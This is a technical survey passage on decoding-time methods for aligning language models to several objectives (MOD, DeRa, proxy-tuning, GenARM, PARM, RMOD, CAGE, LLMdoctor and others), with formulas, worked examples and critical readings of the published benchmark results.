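Preference weights that sum to one also limit the effect of each objective, and adding objectives weakens it further. Suppose the harmlessness model raises the logit of a cautious word by 2 compared with the reference model, and the other specialised models do not change it. With equal weights, the mixture raises the logit by 1 if there are two objectives and by 0.5 if there are four.

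To restore each objective to full strength, the developer can give each one a weight of 1. The weights then sum to K, the reference model no longer cancels, and the formula becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · … · π_K(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)^(K−1)

In the three-token example, suppose the reference model gives "paracetamol", "codeine" and "heat" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The diluted mixture gives them 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.012 nats. The full-strength mixture gives them 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19, a divergence of about 0.044 nats, which is nearly four times as large. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the weights, so restoring K objectives to full strength multiplies the divergence by about K².

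Mixing specialised models can dilute the alignment each one contributes, and the resulting weak alignment is easy to mistake for preserved ability. A mixture of four models may do well at mathematics only because it is still close to the reference model. A fair comparison with fine-tuning has to match the strength of alignment as well as the objectives.

### MOD compared with weight averaging

Shi and colleagues tested MOD with Llama 2 7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They fine-tuned the model on example conversations to make the reference model, then used reinforcement learning to make a specialised model for each objective. They compared MOD with Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of the same specialised models. The table gives the reward models' average scores for each specialised model and for equal mixtures.

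| Model or mixture | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weight averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline result is that MOD's average reward of 0.44 is 12.8% higher than the 0.39 for weight averaging. The percentage means little, because adding 1 to every reward score would reduce it to 3.6% without changing the models.

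The table shows this dilution: the helpfulness model scores 1.91 on its own objective, while the MOD mixture scores 0.15. The humour model alone also has a higher average than MOD. This doesn't contradict the theory, because π* maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the humour model may have moved much further. Shi and colleagues didn't measure that distance, noting that MOD always picks the top-scoring token and so doesn't define a distribution to sample from. Instead, they offer example answers as evidence that MOD stays close to the reference model.

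MOD had the higher weighted score in seven of the ten weight settings tested. Weight averaging scored higher in the other three, all of which gave helpfulness at least 40% of the weight. In all ten settings, weight averaging scored higher on helpfulness, and MOD scored higher on harmlessness and humour. Part of MOD's advantage may therefore come from striking a different balance between the objectives, rather than from reaching a better Pareto front. The reward models that scored the answers were also used to train the specialised models, so the scores may include some over-optimisation.

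MOD also beat weight averaging in most cases on other tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it generally did better than both weight averaging and retraining on the weighted sum. Retraining was better than MOD at balancing harmlessness with humour, and MODPO, the retraining method based on DPO, did slightly better than MOD on a safety task. Shi and colleagues also stopped training the specialised models early, to test MOD on imperfect ones. Averaged over five qualities, MOD scored 59.5, weight averaging 57.8 and the best specialised model 59.0.

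The theoretical case against weight averaging is stronger. Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, for some networks and rewards no average of the specialised models' parameters gives the best distribution. Their example has three possible answers and three objectives, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other two. The reference model gives all three answers the same probability, and β is 1. The ideal specialised models for the three objectives have logits of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

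The network has two layers, and its output depends on the product of their weights. Averaging multiplies a specialised model's contribution by its share λ in both layers, so the averaged model's logits are (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²). With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best logits are (0, 1/3, 2/3), which MOD produces. Averaging with the same numbers as shares gives (0, 1/9, 4/9). No other shares give the best predictions either. Adding a constant t to all the logits doesn't change the predictions, so the shares would have to be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3), which add up to at least 1.39 instead of the required 1.

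In another demonstration, they flipped the signs of two sets of weights in the last two layers of one specialised model. The signs cancel when the network multiplies the two sets, so the model's output stayed the same. MOD depends only on the output, so it was unaffected, but weight averaging became noticeably worse. Real specialised models are unlikely to differ in this way because they start from the same reference model, and the theorem shows only that averaging can fail. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, the two methods are identical.

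### Mixing models with different skills

Shi and colleagues also mixed three larger models from the open TÜLU 2 family. One was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for programming. The other two had 13 billion parameters and were trained with DPO, one on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and the other on more general preferences. BBH tests varied kinds of reasoning, GSM tests school mathematics, Codex tests programming, and ToxiGen measures the percentage of toxic answers. The weights are listed in the order coding, safety, general.

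| Model or mixture | BBH | GSM | Codex | ToxiGen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model (7B) | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.68 | 5.0 |
| Safety model (13B) | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.20 | 0 |
| General preference model (13B) | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.40 | 1.1 |
| MOD, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 21.95 | 0.01 |
| MOD, 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 55.00 | 49.0 | 35.37 | 0.63 |
| MOD, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 52.96 | 44.0 | 45.12 | 0.58 |

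All three mixtures beat each individual model on BBH, and the equal mixture did so by more than six points. Combining models can bring out ability that none of them shows alone. But the equal mixture scored 21.95 at programming, below even the two models without special training in it. Programs are probably hard to mix because one wrong token can break them, and two good programs can solve a problem in incompatible ways. When Shi and colleagues mixed only the coding and safety models in equal parts, the programming score was 36.59, still below the coding model's score but much higher than with three models.

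With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture beat that model on all four tests. The paper reports improvements of 7.9% to 33.3% in reasoning, mathematics and programming. The largest was on GSM, where the coding model was the weakest of the three, and the mixture's score of 44.0 was still lower than that of either 13B model. The mixture also uses two models that are each almost twice the size of the coding model, so some of the gain may come from their size.

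These results are useful evidence about combining skills, but they don't show that MOD preserves general ability during alignment, because the table includes no untuned model for comparison. A BBH score of 55.74 could be above or below what the original 13B model would score under the same conditions. The experiment also departs from the theory, which assumes that the specialised models share a reference model, whereas these models differ in size and training.

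### DeRa: adjusting the strength of alignment

The same formula can change how strongly a single objective acts. DeRa, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced, mixes an aligned model with the reference model it came from. It computes the next token's logits as

z = λ · z_aligned + (1 − λ) · z_ref

At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the aligned model. If the models are ideal and their predictions are mixed over whole answers, the mixture is exactly the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. A developer can therefore try different penalties without retraining, and can set λ above 1 to strengthen the alignment.

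To check the approximation, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They compared DeRa at λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching penalties. A larger model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the win rates were generally close, even for λ above 1. At some of the higher values of λ, the summaries beat those of the original aligned model, so the original penalty had been too strong.

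Setting λ too high damages the text through reward over-optimisation, even though decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one example, with λ at 10, the chat model Zephyr-7B ran words together while warning against making a fake credit card. In another task, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. Raising λ to 2 reduced the invented content, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

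DeRa runs two models, so it doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture, but developers who want to change λ freely afterwards still need to keep the two original models.

### Proxy-tuning: steering a large model with a small pair

MOD and DeRa both need a fine-tuned model of full size. Proxy-tuning needs only a small one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a large frozen model M, a small untuned model S and a tuned copy of the small model, S⁺. At each token they add the difference that tuning made to the small model's logits:

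z = z_M + (z_S⁺ − z_S)

In terms of the earlier formula, the small pair supplies the reward and the large model is the reference model, so the result is proportional to π_M · π_S⁺/π_S. All three models must share a vocabulary, but the method doesn't need access to the large model's weights.

This arrangement protects the large model's knowledge better than an ordinary mixture does. Suppose the large model, asked about the main danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.8 and "drowsiness" 0.2. The small model wrongly favours "drowsiness", giving them 0.4 and 0.6 both before and after tuning. The difference between its tuned and untuned predictions is therefore zero, and proxy-tuning leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. An equally weighted product of the large model and the small tuned one would lower "bleeding" to 0.62.

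Anything the small model forgets during tuning still affects the large model's predictions. If tuning lowered the small model's probability for "bleeding" from 0.4 to 0.2, proxy-tuning would reduce the large model's from 0.8 to 0.6. Freezing the large model thus protects it from gaps in the small model's original knowledge, but not from the small model's alignment tax, the ability it loses during tuning.

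In the main experiment, the frozen models were the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with no training beyond pretraining. The small pair was the pretrained 7-billion-parameter version and its chat version, which was further trained with instruction tuning and RLHF. The table shows the results for the 70B model. For AlpacaFarm, the model answers ordinary requests, and the score is how often a judge prefers its answers. TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions, which the model answers either by multiple choice or freely. The free answers are graded for truth and informativeness.

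| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA: multiple choice | TruthfulQA: true | TruthfulQA: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | – | – |
| 70B, pretrained only | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 60.0 | 93.6 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| 70B chat model (directly tuned) | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 85.8 | 93.8 |

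Liu, Han and colleagues report that, averaged over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the pretrained and directly tuned models at 70B and 91.1% at 13B. At 70B, it removed all the toxicity and closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, but only 53% on mathematics. Its mathematics score was still nine points higher than the small chat model's, so the large model's greater ability was contributing.

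The strongest evidence that proxy-tuning preserves knowledge is that its open-ended answers on TruthfulQA were true more often than the directly tuned model's, by 6.5 points at 70B and 3.2 at 13B. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest from this that steering during decoding may preserve knowledge better than changing the weights. But on the multiple-choice version, the directly tuned 70B model was ahead by 9.1 points. Open-ended answers can also be truthful without showing much knowledge, since a refusal contains no false claims. When they multiplied the small pair's difference by a factor α, truthfulness kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, probably because stronger guidance led to more refusals. Refusals can explain only part of the gain in truthfulness, because the proxy-tuned 70B model was just one point less informative than the directly tuned one.

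TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, tests knowledge more directly. After tuning on such questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 62.7 and the directly tuned one 63.1. At 13B, the scores were 55.9 and 59.5. Because the models were tuned for trivia, these results show how well proxy-tuning works on the task it is used for, not whether it preserves other abilities.

The 70B model's mathematics score rose from 9.6 to 32.0, but this doesn't rule out damage to its abilities either. Tuning draws out abilities that a pretrained model rarely shows, which can hide damage to them.

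An analysis of individual tokens gives some indirect support. In mathematics answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, it most increased the probability of words that open a cautious or corrective sentence, such as "While" and "There". Both findings suggest that the small pair mainly changes how the large model approaches an answer and leaves most of its factual content unchanged.

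Programming was harder to transfer. A 70B model proxy-tuned with a small model trained on code solved 70.7% of the problems in one Python benchmark within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the small model alone and 89.2% for a directly tuned 70B model. On a second benchmark, the small model alone did better than the proxy-tuned model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised in a field.

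Proxy-tuning can also work through a commercial interface that gives very limited access to the model. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 gave only the five most probable tokens at each step, so Liu, Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about recent news. They tuned a small Llama model on relevant articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

These experiments each use one tuned small model, but Shi and colleagues give a version for several objectives:

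z = z_M − z_S + w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits of small models tuned for different objectives. When the weights sum to one, the objectives still reduce one another's influence, but the large model's own logits keep their full weight. This is a better design for keeping general ability than MOD, where the frozen reference model drops out of the formula.

### Models with different tokenisers

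The need for a shared vocabulary is a serious restriction, because different developers usually split text into different tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The paper's method, ByteSampler, finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover the text so far, groups these sequences by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. For example, if the text ends in "warf", the probability of an "a" includes the probabilities of the tokens for both "warfarin" and "warfare". Because every model then predicts from the same small set of bytes, their logits can be added as before.

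This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. The large model's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 27.8% to 59.5% on MMLU, while the small tuned model alone scored 51.9% and 35.2%. MMLU questions have four options, so 27.8% is barely better than guessing. The small pair could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge, and most likely led the large model to reason its way to an answer in the required form.

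Hayase and colleagues did not include a directly tuned Llama model in this comparison. The instruction-tuned version in the OGPSA experiments started from a higher MMLU score (71.07), so the small pair may not have brought out all of the large model's knowledge, though the test procedures differed. Generating text byte by byte is also slower than token by token. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) addresses the same problem for safety, transferring alignment between models with different vocabularies by mixing their logits.

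## Guiding a frozen model with reward models, token by token

MOD and proxy-tuning both steer generation with fine-tuned language models. A developer who has reward models for each objective could instead use their scores directly, since the best distribution under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). But r(x, y) scores a finished answer, and decoding software has to choose each token before the rest of the answer is written.

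Suppose an answer to the warfarin question begins "Ibuprofen is safe". The frozen model continues "for most people, but not with warfarin" 70% of the time, and the finished answer scores 8. The other 30% of the time it stops there, and the answer scores −2. A reward model given only "Ibuprofen is safe" will probably score it about −2, as if it were the whole answer, and steer the decoder away from an opening that usually leads to a high-scoring answer.

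ARGS, a method from 2024, scores half-finished text in this way. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, object that the reward models it uses have learned only from complete answers. In their tests, ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer. Transfer-Q has the frozen model continue the text from each of ten candidate tokens, then scores the continuations. To save time, it cuts each continuation off after 20 tokens, so the reward model still scores incomplete answers. It took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS.

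### Two ways to score half-finished text

One repair is to train a value function, which predicts the reward that the finished answer will get if the frozen model carries on from here:

V(x, y_≤t) = E[r(x, y) | x, y_≤t]

In the example, the value of "Ibuprofen is safe" is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5. Controlled decoding, introduced in 2023, steers with such values. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, train theirs by having the frozen model answer many prompts and scoring each finished answer with the reward model. The value function then learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the answer, by minimising

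Σ_t (V(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y))²

The same prefix can lead to different endings, and the squared error is lowest when the prediction equals their average.

That average is calculated as if the rest of the answer will be generated without guidance. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to 2 or 0 with equal chance. Both have a value of 1, so guidance by value leaves each at 50%. With β = 1, the ideal distribution gives the second token 61%, because the decoder can steer towards the better ending later.

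The other repair is an autoregressive reward model, which gives a score to each token as it comes. Xu and colleagues build one from an ordinary language model π_r and define the reward of an answer as its log-probability under that model:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

They train it on the usual pairs of answers, with the loss

−log σ(β_r log π_r(y_w|x) − β_r log π_r(y_l|x))

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and β_r a scaling constant. This is the DPO loss without the reference model. The labels still compare whole answers, so training has to work out which tokens made the difference. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

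Xu and colleagues prove that every reward has an equivalent that fits this definition, even though a log-probability can't be positive and the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x, z)) from any reward turns it into a log-probability. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the comparisons between answers nor the best distribution. However, the proof concerns whole answers, and sampling one token at a time introduces the same kind of error as in MOD.

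### One step of GenARM

GenARM, the decoding method that uses these reward models, generates a token as follows:

1. The frozen model and the reward model both read the prompt and the text so far.
2. Each outputs a probability for every token v in the vocabulary, π(v) from the frozen model and π_r(v) from the reward model.
3. The decoder computes π(v) · π_r(v)^(1/β) for every token and rescales the results to sum to one.
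4. It samples a token from this distribution and appends it to the text.

With several objectives, there is one reward model for each, and its preference weight becomes part of the exponent:

p(v) ∝ π(v) · π_r1(v)^(w₁/β) · … · π_rK(v)^(w_K/β)

The table shows one step after "For your back, try", with β = 1. The first guided column uses only the harmlessness reward model, and the second weights both reward models equally.

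| Next token | Frozen model | Helpfulness reward model | Harmlessness reward model | Guided by harmlessness | Guided by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| codeine | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| heat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Unlike the reference model in MOD, the frozen model keeps an exponent of 1 whatever the weights, so its knowledge always counts.

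Xu and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, with the instruction-tuned Alpaca-7B as the frozen model and GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM reached a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and did about as well as reinforcement learning rerun for each setting of the weights.

### One reward model for all objectives

GenARM needs as many reward models as there are objectives, and all of them must run at every token. Developers also train them separately, so nothing ensures that they combine well. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. They change each weight matrix θ₀ of a language model to

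θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · M(w) · A

B and A are thin matrices, as in LoRA, and s is a scaling constant. M(w) is a small square matrix, part of which depends on the preference weights. In the experiments, that part had only 16 entries. At each training step, the software draws random preference weights, computes θ(w), and lowers the weighted sum of the objectives' losses.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for given B and A of rank r, this form can reach r² independent directions, compared with r for LoRA. This comparison overstates the advantage, because at any one setting of the weights, multiplying B by M(w) gives an ordinary LoRA of the same rank. The practical benefit is that the same B and A work for every setting.

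Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's shared and objective-specific parts can still interfere with each other. UniARM computes one set of features h for all objectives and uses the preference weights only to rescale and shift them:

h′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h + η

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors γ and η come from written descriptions of the objectives, which the reward model converts to vectors and averages according to the preference weights. Training also includes a loss for predicting which of two answers is better overall under the current preference weights.

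Papers on these methods report two measures. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of the region of reward scores that a method's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. The mean inner product is the average of w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K over the settings tested. It is a poor sign of how closely the answers follow the weights, though the papers treat it as one. A method that ignored the weights and always scored 3 on both objectives would get 3, more than the 2.75 that PARM gets with the 7B frozen model in the table below.

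The table gives results from Xie and colleagues, who used 7B reward models to guide the 7B and 65B versions of Alpaca towards helpfulness and harmlessness. The parameter counts come from a separate experiment of theirs with three objectives.

| Method | Reward models | Trained parameters (three objectives) | Hypervolume, 7B | Inner product, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Inner product, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
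| GenARM | one per objective | 18.87 million | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | one | 6.29 million | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | one | 6.29 million | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

At 7B, MOD had a hypervolume of 88.73 and Rewarded Soups had 68.54. UniARM reached 123.53 without the extra loss, so most of its lead over PARM came from the new architecture. But open reward models supplied the overall labels for that loss, and reward models also scored the finished answers, so UniARM may have learned some of the scoring models' errors.

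All these methods take little compute to train. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, trained each GenARM reward model in 1.6 hours on one graphics card, and PARM's single reward model in the same time. Both methods used about 15 GB of memory because the frozen model and the reward models were all versions of Alpaca-7B, which can share one copy of its weights and differ only in small LoRA add-ons. A 65B frozen model can't share its weights with a 7B reward model, so both have to be in memory.

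### Small reward models and large frozen models

The 65B results are the main practical argument for this approach. None of the researchers trained the 65B model, and Xu and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do so. PARM also worked with a much smaller reward model. Lin and colleagues used a 1.1B reward model to steer the 7B chat version of Llama 2 towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM and 42.92 for the version of MOD that steers with small models.

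The large model's contribution is less clear. Replacing the frozen 7B model with one nine times its size raised GenARM's hypervolume by 14% but UniARM's by only 2%. This may be because UniARM's reward model largely determines the scores, so the frozen model's extra knowledge hardly affects them. The graders measure helpfulness and harmlessness but don't check whether an answer about drug interactions is correct.

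Xu and colleagues also used a 7B reward model to guide frozen, instruction-tuned Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared each with a model of the same size fine-tuned with DPO. The judge scored each by how often it beat the instruction-tuned 7B model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 ordinary requests. GenARM did better than DPO at 7B and almost as well at 13B. At 70B, it closed a little over 70% of the gap between the instruction-tuned model and the DPO version. A small reward model can give a large model much of the benefit of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning the large model itself still worked better.

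### Who sets the weights

GenARM, PARM and UniARM leave the preference weights to the user or operator. Someone who asks about ibuprofen is unlikely to know whether helpfulness should count for 0.6 or 0.8. RMOD, the method that Son and colleagues propose, needs no such choice. It looks for the policy π (the distribution over possible continuations) that does best under the least favourable weights:

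max over π, min over w: λ Σ_g w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

V_g is the value function for objective g, and λ sets how much reward counts relative to distance from the frozen model π_ref. This is a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the total and the other chooses the weights to lower it. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

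For fixed weights, the best policy has the same form as the best distribution under a KL penalty. Substituting it into the objective leaves a problem in the weights alone:

minimise over w: log E[exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g(z))]

where z is a block of text that the frozen model might write next. The problem is convex, so a simple iterative search can find the minimum. In the main experiments, the frozen model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each and the value functions score them. RMOD then finds the least favourable weights, keeps the block with the highest weighted value, and moves on to the next block.

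In the invented scores for the warfarin answers, A gets 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, C gets 7 and 8, and E gets 2 and 9. Always giving C guarantees at least 7 on both objectives. Giving A one time in six and C the rest of the time raises the average on both to 7.33, the best possible guarantee in the game without a KL penalty. The matching weights are 2/3 for helpfulness and 1/3 for harmlessness, which give A and C the same weighted score. RMOD approximates this solution by always keeping the top block, so it loses the small gain from mixing.

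Son and colleagues tested RMOD on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a method won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the frozen model's. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, controlled decoding with equal weights 57.6%, and DPO on both objectives 52.8%. After fine-tuning on RMOD's answers, the model won 57.9% of the time without any guidance, but its weights were no longer frozen. In a test with up to ten objectives, RMOD stayed ahead of equal-weight decoding, but both did worse as objectives were added.

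RMOD's worst-case rule removes the choice of weights, but it has a weakness that a weighted sum doesn't, because its choice of answer depends on the zero point of each reward model. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score can change which objective counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change the preferences that the scores predict or which answer has the highest weighted sum. If a developer subtracted 5 from all the harmlessness scores above, A would score −1, C 3 and E 4 on that objective. Harmlessness would then be the lower score for both A and C, and the rule would give E some of the time.

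Chen and colleagues keep the user's weights but let the objectives compete over how much influence each one has. Their method, CAGE, borrows the common-agency game from economics, in which several parties each pay the same agent to act in their interest. The parties here are the objectives and the agent is the frozen model. At each step, objective j assigns every candidate token v an incentive y_j(v) between 0 and w_j q_j(v), where q_j(v) is the token's reward. The model responds to the total incentive Y(v):

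p(v) ∝ π(v) · exp(Y(v)/τ)

Each objective's payoff is the weighted reward it gets minus the incentive it pays:

Σ_v p(v) · (w_j q_j(v) − y_j(v))

The software adjusts the incentives in turn until no objective can improve its payoff by changing its own.

Chen and colleagues present the game as an alternative to collapsing the objectives into a single score. Yet they prove that, with J objectives, its outcome maximises

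Σ_v p(v) Σ_j w_j q_j(v) − Jτ · KL(p ‖ π) − Jτ · max_v log(π(v)/p(v))

The first term is the ordinary weighted sum. The second is the usual KL penalty, multiplied by the number of objectives. The third penalises the largest fall in any candidate token's probability, which discourages the decoder from ruling a token out. The game therefore amounts to a weighted sum with a stronger penalty for moving away from the frozen model, which could help to keep that model's knowledge and variety.

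On helpfulness and harmlessness, with Alpaca models as the frozen models and 7B reward models as guides, Chen and colleagues report these hypervolumes:

| Method | 7B frozen model | 65B frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | – |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 262.23 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 221.96 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 356.32 |

CAGE's 7B result is 2.3 times the next best result. Stronger guidance may explain part of this gap. With two objectives and τ = 0.1, CAGE's KL coefficient Jτ is only 0.2, while GenARM's blend corresponds to a coefficient of 1. In further runs, CAGE's hypervolume fell from 271 to 219 as τ rose from 0.2 to 0.4. With three objectives, CAGE barely led GenARM (7.26 against 7.17), and GenARM was better at trading harmlessness against humour. CAGE also took three times as long as GenARM.

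PARM ranks below GenARM in this table, but Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found PARM clearly ahead. The three papers used the same dataset and the same 7B frozen model. Their hypervolumes are on different scales, but that should not change the order of the methods. The ranking will remain uncertain until someone outside these groups runs all the methods under the same conditions.

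### Alignment strength compared with fine-tuning

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with fine-tuning. Its method combines a frozen model with a small guide by nearly the same formula as GenARM but trains the guide differently. It first gives the frozen model two opposite instructions, one to be helpful and thorough and the other to play "LazyBot", an assistant that loses points for useful detail. For every token in a set of human-labelled answers, it measures the gap between the log-probabilities under the two instructions. Tokens with a large gap are treated as important and get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers, while tokens with a small gap get none. The cut-off is lenient, since at the published settings a token needs only about 27% of the average gap to count.

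The guide is then trained on these token rewards to make the probability of each continuation proportional to a score based on its rewards, rather than to maximise the total reward. This goal applies to every stretch of text within an answer. It is meant to spread probability over several good answers rather than concentrate it on one.

GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of a model trained with DPO, using 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. All the methods used a 7B model trained with supervised fine-tuning. CARDS, one of the older methods, builds an answer from short segments and rejects those with low scores.

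| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.54 | 3.39 | 72.07 | 26.24 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.30 | 4.14 | 64.56 | 33.37 |
| CARDS | 38.29 | 6.51 | 55.20 | 41.55 |
| GenARM | 49.60 | 5.29 | 45.11 | 52.25 |
| LLMdoctor | 57.80 | 6.40 | 35.80 | 61.00 |

The three methods that apply whole-answer reward models to partial text all lost to DPO, but the two that score individual tokens did not. Xu and colleagues had found nearly the same figures for the first four methods with GPT-4 as judge, including 51.44% for GenARM. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is five or six percentage points, so GenARM is about level with DPO and LLMdoctor is probably better.

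This doesn't show that guidance beats fine-tuning in general. DPO was a single short LoRA run on a 7B model, and better fine-tuning methods exist. The labels also combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one preference, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well each method balances them. In a separate test, LLMdoctor's Pareto front for the two objectives was better than those of GenARM, MOD and Rewarded Soups. Shen and colleagues also used a 7B guide with the 70B Tülu 2 model. After correction for length, the guided model won 82.5% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned 7B model and the 70B DPO version won 82.0%, which is a tie but still better than GenARM's result at that size.

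### Where guidance breaks

The reward models that guide decoding are trained on a limited range of data. In the tests with Alpaca, they learned from about 8,000 pairs of answers to questions mostly about safety, but during decoding they influence every token on every subject, including chemistry and French. Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and programming to future work, and Chen and colleagues list their method's dependence on the quality of the reward models as a limitation. Strong guidance can also lead to reward over-optimisation, as in fine-tuning.

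An autoregressive reward model changes the frozen model's predictions even on unfamiliar subjects. It would leave them unchanged only if it gave every token the same probability, but a reward model built from a language model still favours the words that the language model considered likely. In the earlier example, the large model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.8 and "drowsiness" 0.2 as the main danger of ibuprofen with warfarin, while the small model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose training doesn't change the small model's predictions here. Proxy-tuning subtracts the small model's original predictions, so "bleeding" would stay at 0.8. GenARM doesn't subtract them, so its reward model would lower "bleeding" to 0.73 at β = 1, although neither answer is more helpful or harmless in tone than the other.

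Stronger guidance makes this worse. Shen and colleagues prove that as the exponent on the reward model grows, the decoder ends up choosing only the tokens that the reward model rates highest. The frozen model then matters only for breaking ties. In the example, "bleeding" falls as follows:

| Exponent on the reward model (1/β) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bleeding" | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

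Published experiments have used such strengths. When Xu and colleagues traced GenARM's Pareto front, they kept the helpfulness exponent plus a fifth of the harmlessness exponent equal to 1, so the harmlessness exponent was 5 at the harmless end of the front. The proof also applies to LLMdoctor, which multiplies probabilities in the same way, although Shen and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem. LLMdoctor's score against DPO peaked at an exponent of 0.8 and then fell, while its answers became steadily less varied as the exponent increased.

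Like MOD and proxy-tuning, GenARM and similar methods need the guide and the frozen model to share a vocabulary. The small guides in these experiments all came from the same family as the large models they steered, such as Alpaca, Tülu 2 or Llama. A developer whose frozen model has no small relative with the same tokeniser could convert both models' predictions to bytes, as Hayase and colleagues did for proxy-tuning. They could also use a value function that scores blocks of text, because the software can retokenise each finished block for the value function.

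## Choosing among candidate answers

In best-of-N, the frozen model writes N complete answers to the same prompt, reward models score them on each objective, and the software returns the answer with the highest weighted sum. The reward models don't influence individual words, whereas a reward model that guides every token can spoil any word of an answer through its errors. They score only complete answers, and they can use a different tokeniser from the frozen model's. If the preference weights change, the software only has to recalculate the weighted sums from the same scores.

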